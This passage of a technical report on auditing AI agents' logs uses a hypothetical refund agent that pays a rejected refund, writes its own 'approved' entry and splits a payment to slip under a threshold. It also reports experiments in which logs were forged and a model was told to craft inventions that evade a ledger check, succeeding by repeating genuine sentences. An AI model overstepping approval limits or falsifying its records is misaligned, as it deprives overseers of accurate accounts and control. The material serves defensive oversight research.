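Zhao derives three conditions for a supported verdict. The first is coverage, which means that something must rule out an unrecorded violation, usually a record of the same actions not written by the audited party.

Auditors already split this into two tests. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 315 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), the Irish regulator's text of the international standard on identifying risks in accounts, distinguishes *occurrence*, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness. Suppose the processor lists 2,000 large refunds and the agent's log lists 1,997. Tracing each log entry to a payment tests occurrence, while tracing each payment back to a log entry tests completeness and finds the three missing refunds. Comparing totals is not enough, since a log that omitted three real refunds and included three failed ones would also total 2,000.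 The Irish text lists accuracy separately, which is needed here because a refund that the agent logged as $490 but paid as $4,900 would pass both tests if the auditor matched only order numbers.

Approval must also cover the exact action. For an email, that means the recipient and the attachment; for a refund, it means the order, the payee and the amount. If a manager approves "the refund for order 5512" and the agent pays $900 instead of $600, a record of the approval without the amount fits both a proper payment and an improper one, so the same-records argument applies again. Zhao found this gap in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as its recipient. An earlier IETF draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), provides for audit trails to record the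 user an agent acts for, but this doesn't show what the user agreed to.

Zhao is wary of making managers approve every refund one at a time, because people who confirm hundreds of requests may stop reading them. A single approval that lists thirty orders, with a payee and a limit for each, can be checked just as well. Neither kind of approval shows that the manager understood what she approved.

Finally, the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity, because a log can be intact and still leave events out. The retailer's log in the opening section, for example, was signed but was missing a rejection.

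### How much of each action a log keeps

Nian and colleagues offer two measures that put numbers on these gaps. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. *Record fidelity* is the share of the necessary fields that survive, averaged over the actions that do appear:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant actions with any trace in the record}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

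$$\text{fidelity}=\text{average, over actions with a trace, of}\ \frac{\text{necessary fields recorded}}{\text{necessary fields}}$$

A log can have perfect coverage but almost no fidelity. For example, it might record every call the agent made to the refund tool but omit the amount, the payee and who approved it.

In the refund example, a log with 1,997 of the 2,000 large refunds has coverage of 99.85%. If each entry needs five fields (order, payee, amount, approver and time of approval) and the log never includes the approver, fidelity is 80%. Both scores are high, but the claim is undecidable for every refund because it depends on the approver. More generally, Nian and colleagues prove that if a field required by a policy is missing from every relevant entry, the log cannot be used to determine whether the policy was followed, however many events it contains. An overseer should therefore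 check which fields are missing before considering how many are missing.

Coverage also cannot be calculated from the log alone, because its denominator is the number of actions that really took place. The retailer can calculate 99.85% only because it has the processor's list. The three refunds missing from the log may be the ones that nobody approved, so no score below 100% is enough to support a claim about "every" refund. Nian and colleagues do not say what scores are good enough.

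### Where the assumptions could fail

Zhao's proofs rest on a simple model of who writes what, and each of its assumptions could fail at the retailer.

The email case needs a gateway that every email must pass through. The retailer's equivalent is its payment processor, but an agent might also be able to issue store credit, use a second payment provider or ask a shop assistant to refund a customer at the till. None of those would appear on the processor's list. Zhao accepts that no record can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. The auditor can reduce the risk by finding out what the agent can do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists the scope of an agent's credentials among the things auditors need to see, and an agent with no credentials for the second provider probably didn't pay through it.

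The model also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control, but in the email case they are other teams at the same firm. The assumption is reasonable if the worry is that the agent, or the team running it, has made a mistake. It is much less reasonable if the whole firm would be fined for a violation. The firm is then the audited party and owns all three logs, so by Zhao's argument no sound rule could return "supported". Where full independence is impossible, *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends stating the shared assumptions and the remaining risk.

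Another assumption is that the audited party may omit actions but never records one it did not take. Harnesses can do both, as the falsified logs in Dai and colleagues' experiment showed. Without this assumption, some contradictions are weaker. In state C, the gateway shows that an email left the firm, but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. Still, few operators would invent evidence against themselves, so the main danger is probably a software fault that attributes an employee's email to the agent.

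In the model, an approval made under a signed-in account also counts as the account holder's own. But staff share passwords, and an agent that can operate a manager's browser might be able to approve its own refunds.

### The refund claim, rewritten

The retailer's claim could take this form (the policy details are invented, like the rest of the example):

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as reported | A person approved every refund above $500. |
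| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4. Before the agent pays out more than $500 on an order, a signed-in manager must approve it in the approval system, naming the order, the payee and a maximum amount. All payments on one order count together. One approval may list several orders. |
| Actions and period | Refunds that the agent paid to a card or bank account from 1 to 31 March, by time of payment. Store credit is excluded. |
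| Records and writers | List of payments, with the credentials used for each (payment processor); approvals and rejections (approval system, run by another team at the retailer, which sends the auditor a copy every day); agent's log (harness). |
| Contradicted if | The agent made a payment that needed approval, and the approval records, complete for the relevant time, contain none that covers it. |
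| Supported if | The processor's list is complete, every payment that needed approval matches an earlier one, and the agent had no other means of paying a card or bank account. |
| Otherwise | Undecidable, with the missing record named. |
| Out of reach | Whether the manager read what she approved. |

This version catches the $900 refund that the agent split into two payments of $450, because payments on the same order now count together. The agent's own log also matters much less, since the auditor mostly compares the processor's list with the approval records.

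The signed log shows refund 31207 as approved, but Ortiz rejected it. The approval system contains the rejection and no later approval, and the processor's records show that the agent paid the refund anyway, so the claim is contradicted. If the retailer had lost that afternoon's approval records, the verdict on this refund would be undecidable, even with the signed entry.

Under the new wording, a refund that a manager approved by telephone breaks the policy, even though a person did approve it. The retailer can require managers to enter those approvals in the system before the agent pays. Alternatively, it can write a policy that allows telephone approvals and accept that an auditor will not be able to confirm them without some record of the calls.

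Zhao recommends that the firm in the email case have its gateway check for a grant before delivering each email. The retailer could likewise arrange for the processor to refuse any payment that lacks a required approval, which would prevent most exceptions and leave an outside record of each check. It could also have the agent list the approval number beside every large refund in its monthly report, so that a reader who doubts a line can look up the approval.

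## Can a reader tell from a record alone that it is incomplete or false?

An auditor checking the rewritten refund claim can compare the agent's log with the payment processor's list and the approval system, but many overseers have only the log. A log written by the audited party cannot prove a claim about "every" refund, because a hidden refund might leave no trace. Real omissions and forgeries may leave some, such as a later step that makes no sense without the deleted one. *Hearsay*, the study by Dai and colleagues that produced the SWE-agent and hash-chain results described earlier, measured how much a careful reader notices in practice. It is named after the legal rule that a party cannot prove something by offering its own out-of-court statement.

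### Tasks, readers and labels

The researchers gave coding agents fourteen software faults to fix. Eight re-created production failures, such as a "dry run" option that changed data anyway, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs. Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) attempted each task twice, with a limit of seven minutes. This made 140 primary runs with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran 84 more with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. A sandbox around every run kept its own log, so they knew what had happened regardless of what the harness recorded.

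Three AI readers (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each received a harness's record of a run and two files made by the researchers, which contained the failing test's output before the run and the final changes to the code. Each reader listed the agent's steps, named the fault, said whether the agent had fixed it, and quoted passages in support. In separate sessions, each reader judged whether anyone had altered the record. Thirty-three volunteers, acquaintances of the researchers rather than auditors, each did one part of this work.

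A program then labelled every quoted passage according to who or what wrote it, ignoring the reader's opinion of it. In one record, a tool's output confirms that a test file is unchanged, and the agent then writes that all checks pass. The tool's output counts as *corroborated*, because it does not rest on the agent's word, while the agent's message counts as *narration*. A stricter label, *independently witnessed*, covers only text that the harness did not write, which here means the researchers' two files. Volunteers agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled passages. In seven of the other cases, they would have changed the label from corroborated to narration, so the program, if anything, labelled too many passages as corroborated.

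### Right answers on weak evidence

These are the results for the primary runs:

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Corroborated, by the program | Independently witnessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 96% | 41% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 16% |

For diagnosis, then, the records are useful. From the final code alone, the same readers named the fault in only 17%, 14% and 3% of runs. A majority of the volunteers named it in 11 of the 14 runs they read. (The exact levels depend on who marks the answers. The table uses the majority of three AI graders, and the strictest of them would have put Gemini at 49%.)

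The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Claude overstated the corroborated share of its quotations by 18 points, Gemini by 55 and DeepSeek by 46. At the median, the readers also listed only 33% to 40% of the commands and file changes that the sandbox had logged for the task's files, though the steps they did list had usually happened.

A reader of the refund log might therefore correctly conclude that refunds went wrong when managers stopped answering, but then cite the agent's own "approved" entries as proof that the earlier refunds were fine. An overseer who uses an AI reader should ask it for exact quotations and have a program look up who wrote each one, because an AI reader asked whether its evidence is independent will answer yes too often.

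### Spotting an altered record

To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers made 115 altered copies of records from the primary runs. They deleted an entry from 46 of them, rewrote an entry in 28 (for example, changing a failed test to a passed one), and added an invented entry to 41. Readers saw altered and clean copies separately. Three volunteers judged each copy, and the table gives their majority verdict.

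| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Difference (points) | Deletions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Inventions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 43.5 | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 43.5 | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 28.7 | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Volunteers | 37% | 10% | 26.9 | 35% | 25% | 46% |

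Gemini has the highest detection rate, but its false alarm rate exceeds Claude's by just as much as its detection rate does. If one log in ten is false, then out of 1,000 logs Claude would flag 49 of the 100 false ones and 47 of the 900 clean ones, so about half of its flags would be correct. Gemini would flag 85 false logs and 375 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct.

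*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate can be badly misleading when the false alarm rate is not reported. The test planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A small AI judge, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that had not changed the reply. Its input was the same as for a clean run, and it flagged clean runs just as often, so it could not have detected the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. AI readers can evidently do well when they have the evidence and are told to check it, but an altered record may no longer contain that evidence.

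Some of Gemini's false alarms came from placeholders that the researchers had substituted for long repeated passages. Gemini flagged 18 of the 20 clean SWE-agent records, which contained many of these placeholders. An operator who blacks out customers' names before handing over a log may cause similar false alarms.

It is hard to say how well these rates apply to real forgeries. The researchers kept repairing their alterations until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could pick out the altered one in only 57.5% of pairs, so a careless forgery would probably be easier to detect. Some rewritten test results still had the original error messages beside them, so a more careful forgery could be harder to detect.

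### Why omissions are harder to notice

All four rows of the table show a lower rate for deletions than for inventions. Other work has found the same weakness in language models under easier conditions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models both an original document and an edited one and asked what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that models scored 86% or more at finding insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. The suggested cause is that a model's attention mechanism compares pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to compare. Those models are more than a year old, but someone reading a log has a harder task because they have no original to compare it with.

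People may not share this weakness. The clinical-notes paper cites an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The *Hearsay* volunteers found 16 of 46 deletions and 19 of 41 inventions, a difference too small to show whether people are worse at spotting deletions.

Marking each gap with a placeholder substantially helped the models in *AbsenceBench* identify missing text. Consecutive entry numbers might similarly help a reader notice missing log entries, as long as the harness assigns each number before deciding whether to keep the entry.

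Dai and colleagues also tested readers on the 28 records that a harness had falsified without breaking its own hash chain. Half lacked the model's first reply, and the other half ended with a false statement that the agent had re-run every test and that all had passed. When asked what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that statement in all 14 cases, but labeled it as the agent's words. When asked whether the record was faithful, it called all 14 unfaithful because they contained no output from such a test run.

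The direct question did not help detect the missing replies. Claude called 7 of those 14 records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records as suspect and 11 of 14 honest ones. An overseer should still ask the direct question, since it takes almost no effort and catches claims whose supporting output should be in the record but is missing.

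### What harnesses leave out without anyone forging anything

SWE-agent does not save the tool calls it refuses. Omissions like this are a more common problem than deliberate falsification, which few overseers will face. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) are missing from the saved records. The harness discarded 21 because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because they included an argument the harness did not accept. The other two are unexplained.

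How often this happened depended heavily on the model. SWE-agent produced 28 records with each model, using the same logging code, and the researchers classed 4 as misleading with Claude, 12 with DeepSeek and 15 with GPT-5.5. A retailer that switches its agent to a new model could therefore get a much less complete log without changing how it keeps logs.

The audit of sixteen frameworks described in the opening section suggests that few developers have built anything to catch such gaps. The researchers also graded each framework's main session record. Fourteen frameworks got the lowest grade, meaning that they keep no lasting record or that the software rewrites or deletes it in normal use. Aider and DeepSeek's harness were one grade higher because their records only grow, but each record has a single writer. None of the sixteen had a second writer. The sample includes OpenAI's Codex and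 Google's Gemini CLI but omits Claude Code, whose source is not public. All sixteen are tools for coding or general agent work, so the audit gives little evidence about commercial customer-service agents. Human reviewers checked other properties, so only AI models have confirmed that none of the sixteen keeps a record an outsider could check.

### Comparing a record with an outside ledger

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second log, which they call a ledger, written by a process that the harness does not control. Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so the ledger records activity at those two points. A proxy logs each request to the model and each reply, and the sandbox logs each program started and each file changed. The sandbox log is necessary because, as *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out, a transcript can contain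 a command that the harness never ran.

A program splits both accounts into units, each one message from the model, one set of tool arguments or one tool result. It then compares them in both directions:

1. It takes each unit in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's record. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
2. It takes each unit in the record and looks for it in the ledger. A unit that is missing from the ledger is an invention or a rewrite.

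The two comparisons correspond to an auditor's tests of completeness and occurrence. Refund 31207, which Ortiz rejected before the agent filled in the approval field itself, shows how they differ. If the rejection went back to the model as a tool result, it is in the ledger but not in the log, so the first comparison detects the omission. The second comparison finds nothing wrong, because the agent did write "approved by J. Ortiz" and those words are in both records. A ledger of this kind shows whether the harness accurately recorded what the agent said, not whether it was true.

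These two comparisons exposed the 28 records falsified during the run, and the researchers then tested them on altered copies of other records:

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, with the matching rules written on these same records | 98 of 115 | Not comparable, since the program could consult the clean copy |
| DeepSeek runs, not used in writing the rules | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 before later exemptions) |
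| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 37 false alarms in the second row arose because harnesses legitimately write some things that never pass through the model, such as the last tool result of a run. Each record format therefore needs a short list of exemptions. The researchers wrote part of that list after reading the DeepSeek records, so the figure of 1 is too favorable. The third row is a fairer test because they published the rules and exemptions in their repository before the first run. The first comparison did report missing units in 15 of those 84 clean records, but these reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

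A comparison that never raises false alarms might be too lax to detect anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared all 199 clean records in the second and third rows with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one. In the last row, the scoring script, which was finalized in advance, could not read one harness's database export properly and found only 3 of 8 deletions there. It found all 8 after the researchers decoded the export.

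DeepSeek V4 Pro also received the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, with instructions to add inventions that would go unnoticed. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. All 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence was in the ledger and not how many times. A one-line change allowing most ledger entries to match only once stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records. Approvals are an obvious target for this trick, since the same few words recur hundreds of times a month. Including the order number and amount in each approval would make a repeated one much easier to catch.

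### What the ledger cannot see

A harness could also deceive the model itself. In 14 runs, the researchers intercepted test results and changed any failures to passes before the model or the record received them. Eleven of these runs contained failures to change. The model side of the ledger then held the same false result as the record, so comparing the two would not have revealed the change. The environment side had logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. Checking this code revealed the change in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary ones. In two runs, the fault remained at the end. Claude got both right from the record alone but both wrong when it also had the ledger, presumably because the false result now appeared in a second source.

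This is a good reason to have a program make the comparison. Adding the ledger to what the AI readers received in the primary runs changed how often they named the fault by at most about two points. It raised the share of their quotations that were independently witnessed by 12 points for Claude and 5 for each of the others. Nobody tested whether the ledger helps readers find alterations.

The comparison misses some changes. The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only its exit code. The second comparison also does not cover the prompts that the harness sends to the model, because no outside party has a record of what a user typed. This second gap is serious for the retailer if managers approve refunds by chat, because their approvals reach the model as prompts and a harness could invent one and still pass the comparison. The retailer would need a separate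 record from the chat service or the approval system, as in the rewritten claim.

The ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it, which in these experiments was the operator. However, the model's provider keeps its own copies of calls. In the three-harness GPT-5.5 test, the researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. On the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so an auditor cannot count on getting a full set.

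The mechanism takes only about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 for each record format, and adds roughly a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks, though the researchers' version held 2.78 times as much because it kept every version of files that two harnesses rewrite at each step. The ledger also holds a second copy of any customer details that pass through the model, and someone has to protect that copy.

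This evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes with a single operator, and the researchers made most of the alterations themselves. An agent that handles refunds for a month would produce far longer records, probably in a format that needs new matching rules. To test those rules the same way, a retailer could settle them in advance, delete entries from copies of its own logs and add false ones, then count the alterations the rules detect and the unaltered logs they wrongly flag.

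## How much does checking a sample show?

If the payment processor's list and the approval records are in good order, a program can match all 2,000 large refunds and the auditor doesn't need to sample. She needs a sample for checks that a person has to do, such as reading a chat message to see whether "ok" referred to this refund, or asking a manager whether the click recorded under her name was hers. At five minutes each, 60 of these checks take five hours.

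### The chance of finding an exception

Suppose a share *p* of the large refunds went out without approval. A refund picked at random was approved with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent picks are all approved with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rest of the time, the auditor finds at least one exception:

$$P(\text{at least one exception in } n \text{ checks})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With 5% unapproved, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding an exception. With 1% unapproved, they have a 45% chance.

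Usually the auditor finds no unapproved refunds in the sample and wants to know what share of the month's refunds could still be unapproved. The conventional upper limit is the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* refunds would have only a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. If 60 sampled refunds are all clean, up to about 5% of the month's refunds, or 100, could still be unapproved. If 299 are clean, the limit is about 1%, or 20 refunds. The 3 depends on the choice of 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations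 for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other levels, and at 99% the 3 becomes 4.6.

These limits mean that if 5% or more of the refunds were unapproved, 60 random checks would find no unapproved refunds at most about one time in twenty. It does not follow that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The simple formula allows the same refund to be picked twice, because each pick is made from the full set. The figures in the table below are for an auditor who never checks the same refund twice.

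| Unapproved refunds among 2,000 | Chance that 60 checks find one | Chance that 299 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | Nearly 100% | 58 |
| 20 | 46% | 96% | 277 |
| 5 | 14% | 56% | 901 |
| 1 | 3% | 15% | 1,900 |

In the bottom row, the chance of catching the one bad refund equals the share of refunds checked. Checking 1,900 takes 158 hours, so she might as well check them all.

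Sixty clean checks are 23 times as likely if managers approved every refund as if 100 refunds went unapproved, but only 1.03 times as likely as if a single refund did. These likelihood ratios make the sample good evidence against widespread failure, but almost no evidence that managers approved every refund. If one of the 60 refunds was unapproved, the upper limit on the rate of unapproved refunds rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

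### Checkers who miss exceptions

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical harms, recommends asking two questions when a study reports no harm: how many patients it followed and how thoroughly it looked. The formula above deals only with the first. If a checker recognises a share *s* of the exceptions put in front of her, each check exposes one with probability *sp*, and the chance of finding at least one becomes

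$$1-(1-sp)^n$$

A checker who spots half of the exceptions needs about 598 clean checks, not 299, to exclude a 1% rate.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, did this calculation for transcripts. They used AI scanners to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as answers left where the agent could read them. To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of transcripts, a reader who catches every flaw needs to check 59 transcripts and find none. A person who catches 80% of flaws needs about 75, and a scanner that catches half needs 119. They call 50% a conservative assumption for scanners, but when they compared two scanner models with human graders on four kinds of flaw, the detection rate was below 50% in five of the eight pairings of model and flaw. The lowest rate was 17%, which would require about 350 transcripts,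 though its confidence interval ran from 0 to 46%.

All these sample sizes depend on people verifying each flag, so that false alarms don't count as exceptions. They also depend on *s*, which takes a lot of reading to measure. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed violations for a usable estimate, and if one transcript in ten contains a violation, someone has to read about 1,000 to collect them. The retailer could plant unapproved refunds instead, but planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had seen the answers, the scanners almost always flagged them. Agents that had the answers but weren't told to reveal this often left no clear sign of it.

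The formula also assumes that the checker is equally likely to miss every kind of exception. Suppose the auditor recognises every missing approval but no forged ones. She may catch half of the exceptions in a typical year, but in a month when all the exceptions are forgeries, she will catch none, however many refunds she checks.

### Lost records

Suppose the retailer has lost the approval records for 160 of the 2,000 refunds. The auditor draws 300 from the remaining 1,840 and finds them all approved. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 1,840, or about 18, may be unapproved. The sample tells her nothing about the other 160, so all of those may be unapproved too. The upper limit is therefore 178 refunds, or 8.9%. In general, with *N* refunds and *M* lost records, it is

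$$\frac{M+\frac{3}{n}(N-M)}{N}$$

Checking every surviving record would take another 128 hours and lower the limit only to 8%. If the retailer recovered 80 of the lost records and the auditor drew her sample of 300 from the enlarged set, the limit would fall to about 5%.

This is a worst case. If a disk failure destroyed records at random, the lost ones probably resemble the rest, and the true limit is nearer 1%. But the auditor needs a reason to believe the loss was random, since an approval that was never given looks the same as one whose record was lost. Random loss is plausible if all 160 gaps date from one server outage, but not if they fall in the week when managers stopped answering. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime surveys, where an absence of reported burglaries means much more when 99% of residents have replied than when 10% have.

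IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish text of the international standard on sampling, requires a financial auditor to count a selected item as a deviation, meaning a failure of the control she is testing, if she cannot examine it and has no suitable alternative test. It gives lost documents as an example. She may substitute another item only if the test doesn't apply to the first one, as with a properly voided cheque. In a sample of 300 from all 2,000 refunds, she should therefore expect about 24 lost records and a deviation rate of 8%. If she replaced the lost records with surviving ones, she would get a sample with no deviations and a misleading limit of 1% on the deviation rate.

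Zhao would call it undecidable whether the agent broke the policy in those 24 refunds. This does not conflict with the standard, because an auditor following it is judging whether she can rely on the approval process, and lost records are a good reason not to.

IAASA also requires that every item have a chance of selection and that there be evidence the list is complete. If the agent's log omits three refunds, an auditor who draws from that log cannot select them, so she should draw from the processor's list. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes that every important record should state which population it covers, what it excludes and why, and whether the observation behind it finished. The paper cites a company that excluded 82 of the 3,413 public addresses it monitored because its readings of them might have been incomplete. For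 74 of the 82, the response stopped exactly at the size limit of the program reading it. A valid hash of such a response covers only the part the program read.

### Errors that repeat within a run

An agent's errors tend to cluster. Once it has inferred that managers approve everything, it may skip approval for every later refund in the same run. Suppose the month consists of 100 runs with 20 large refunds each. The auditor could check 300 refunds by reading 15 whole runs, which is convenient because she has to understand each transcript only once. But the 20 refunds in a run are not 20 separate pieces of evidence about the agent. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent checks such a sample is worth:

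$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of refunds checked in each run, and *ρ* measures how strongly outcomes within a run are correlated. *ρ* is 0 if refunds in the same run are no more alike than refunds from different runs, and 1 if each run is either wholly approved or wholly unapproved. The denominator is called the design effect. It arises because each refund is checked with *m* − 1 others from its run, and its correlation with each of them adds *ρ* times as much variance to the average as the refund adds by itself.

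| *ρ* | Design effect | Independent checks that 300 are worth | Upper limit if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 103 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 18% |

The limits in the last column are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average and a clean sample is a special case. The auditor also can't estimate *ρ* from a clean sample, since it contains no errors to compare, and would have to use earlier months or tests instead.

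It is better to pick the 300 refunds at random from the whole month, because the 1% limit then holds for that month no matter how the errors cluster. Clustering still matters if she wants to predict how the agent will behave next month. With three refunds from each of the 100 runs and a *ρ* of 0.5, her 300 checks are equivalent to only 150 independent checks for that prediction.

Mohl and colleagues assume that transcripts are independent. They suggest that strong correlation between tasks may make their intervals too wide, though probably only modestly. But if a reviewer reads only some of the clusters, the design effect implies that the intervals are too narrow.

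IAASA advises against drawing conclusions about a whole population from blocks of neighbouring items, because neighbours tend to be alike. That similarity helps auditors follow up exceptions. If several deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may test every item with that feature. Similarly, an overseer who found an exception in the refund agent's log would read the rest of the run.

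### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

The retailer's auditor has good reason to look hardest at the last week of the month, when managers were slow to answer. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 large refunds fall in that week and she has time for 300 checks. By the rule of three, these are the most exceptions that could remain if every check is clean:

| How she spends 300 checks | Last week (400 refunds) | Whole month (2,000 refunds) |
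|---|---|---|
| At random across the month | 20 | 20 |
| 150 in the last week, 150 in the rest (stratified) | 8 | 32 |
| All in the last week (risk-based) | 4 | 1,604 |

The whole-month figure in the second row is for the worst case, in which all the exceptions are in the weeks she sampled more thinly. In the third row, she has no evidence about 1,600 refunds.

A risk-based sample is still a sensible way to begin, because one exception is enough to refute the claim and she is more likely to find one where the approval process was under strain. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs with tool errors, runs that came close to a length limit and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. She could also check refunds that were approved within a second or two or resubmitted after a rejection. *Hodoscope* (2026) offers a way to score a risk ranking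 by the share of actions a reviewer inspects before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. If 20 of the 2,000 refunds are unapproved, a reviewer reading in random order would reach the first after about 95 refunds on average, so a risk ranking is worth using only if it does better than that.

A sample that favours suspicious items can also yield a fair estimate of the overall rate if the auditor weights the results. Mohl and colleagues did this when they sent people both transcripts that the scanners had flagged and transcripts that they had passed. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of the 2,000 refunds. The auditor checks 50 of these and 50 of the other 1,900, and finds ten exceptions in the first group and one in the second. Each flagged refund she checked stands for two, and each unflagged one stands for 38. Her estimate is therefore 20 + 38 = 58 exceptions, or 2.9% of all refunds, although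 11% of the refunds she checked were exceptions. The estimate is fragile because it would have been 20 if she had found no exceptions in the unflagged group, and 96 if she had found two.

### Who draws the sample

If the retailer chooses the 60 refunds, it can find 60 approved ones as easily in a month with 100 exceptions as in a month with none, so the likelihood ratio of the clean sample is 1. Advance notice can weaken the check almost as much. If the agent or the staff know that the auditor will look at every fiftieth refund, they can get approval for those and skip the others. IAASA tells auditors who pick items by hand to avoid predictable habits, such as passing over items that are hard to locate. Auditors who use a fixed interval must make sure it does not coincide with a pattern in the data.

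Timing is another weak point. A retailer that learns which refunds are in the sample before it hands over their records has time to repair them, and a manager could add 60 missing approvals in an afternoon. A safer order is:

1. The retailer gives the auditor all the records, or a hash of each one, which fixes their contents.
2. The auditor picks the refunds with a random number generator that the retailer could not have predicted.
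3. The retailer produces any details it has held back, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.

In the rewritten refund claim, the approval system sends the auditor a copy every day, which takes care of the first step.

### Misbehaviour too rare to sample

Some failures are serious enough to matter even at rates far below 1%. Ruling out a failure rate of one run in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. *PosteriorBench* (2026) starts from this problem and looks for ways to draw probable transcripts that show a given behaviour without waiting for it to turn up by chance.

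A common approach is importance sampling. Researchers sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model produces transcript *y* with probability *p*(*y*) and the altered one with probability *q*(*y*), each bad transcript from the altered model counts as *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*):

$$\hat P(\text{bad})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{bad } y_i}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

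Suppose an agent skips approval in one run in 10,000, and an altered version skips it in half of its runs but in otherwise similar ways. Each bad run of the altered version then counts as 1/5,000 of a bad run, the ratio of the two rates. A thousand runs of the altered version give about 500 bad ones, which count as 0.1 of a bad run. Dividing by a thousand gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the original agent's actual rate. A thousand runs of the original agent would probably have included no bad ones.

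*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that this method is weak when the altered model hardly ever fails in some of the ways the original does. If the altered model skips approvals but almost never forges them, most samples will contain no forgeries and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally a sample will include a forgery with an enormous weight, which will make the estimate far too high. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies rare failures in models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose, as a commercial refund agent may well have been.

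These methods require running the model many times and knowing the probabilities it assigns to its own text, so usually only the developer can use them. They also estimate what an agent would do on test inputs. An auditor could use the estimate to decide how suspicious to be before she starts, but she would still have to check the refunds to learn what happened in March.

### Checks as a deterrent

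Checking can also deter misreporting. A party that cares only about its average outcome will report honestly if *cF* is greater than *g*, where *c* is the chance that a check exposes a false report, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from getting away with it. Suppose that skipping an approval saves $10 of a manager's time and the auditor checks 60 of the 2,000 refunds, or 3%. The penalty for each unapproved refund she finds must then exceed $333, or $667 if she recognizes only half of the unapproved refunds she checks.

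If the penalty instead applies to the whole monthly report, *c* is the chance that the sample contains at least one unapproved refund. With 60 perfect checks, that chance is 46% when 20 refunds are unapproved and 3% when only one is. The penalty therefore does more to discourage skipping approval often than skipping it once.

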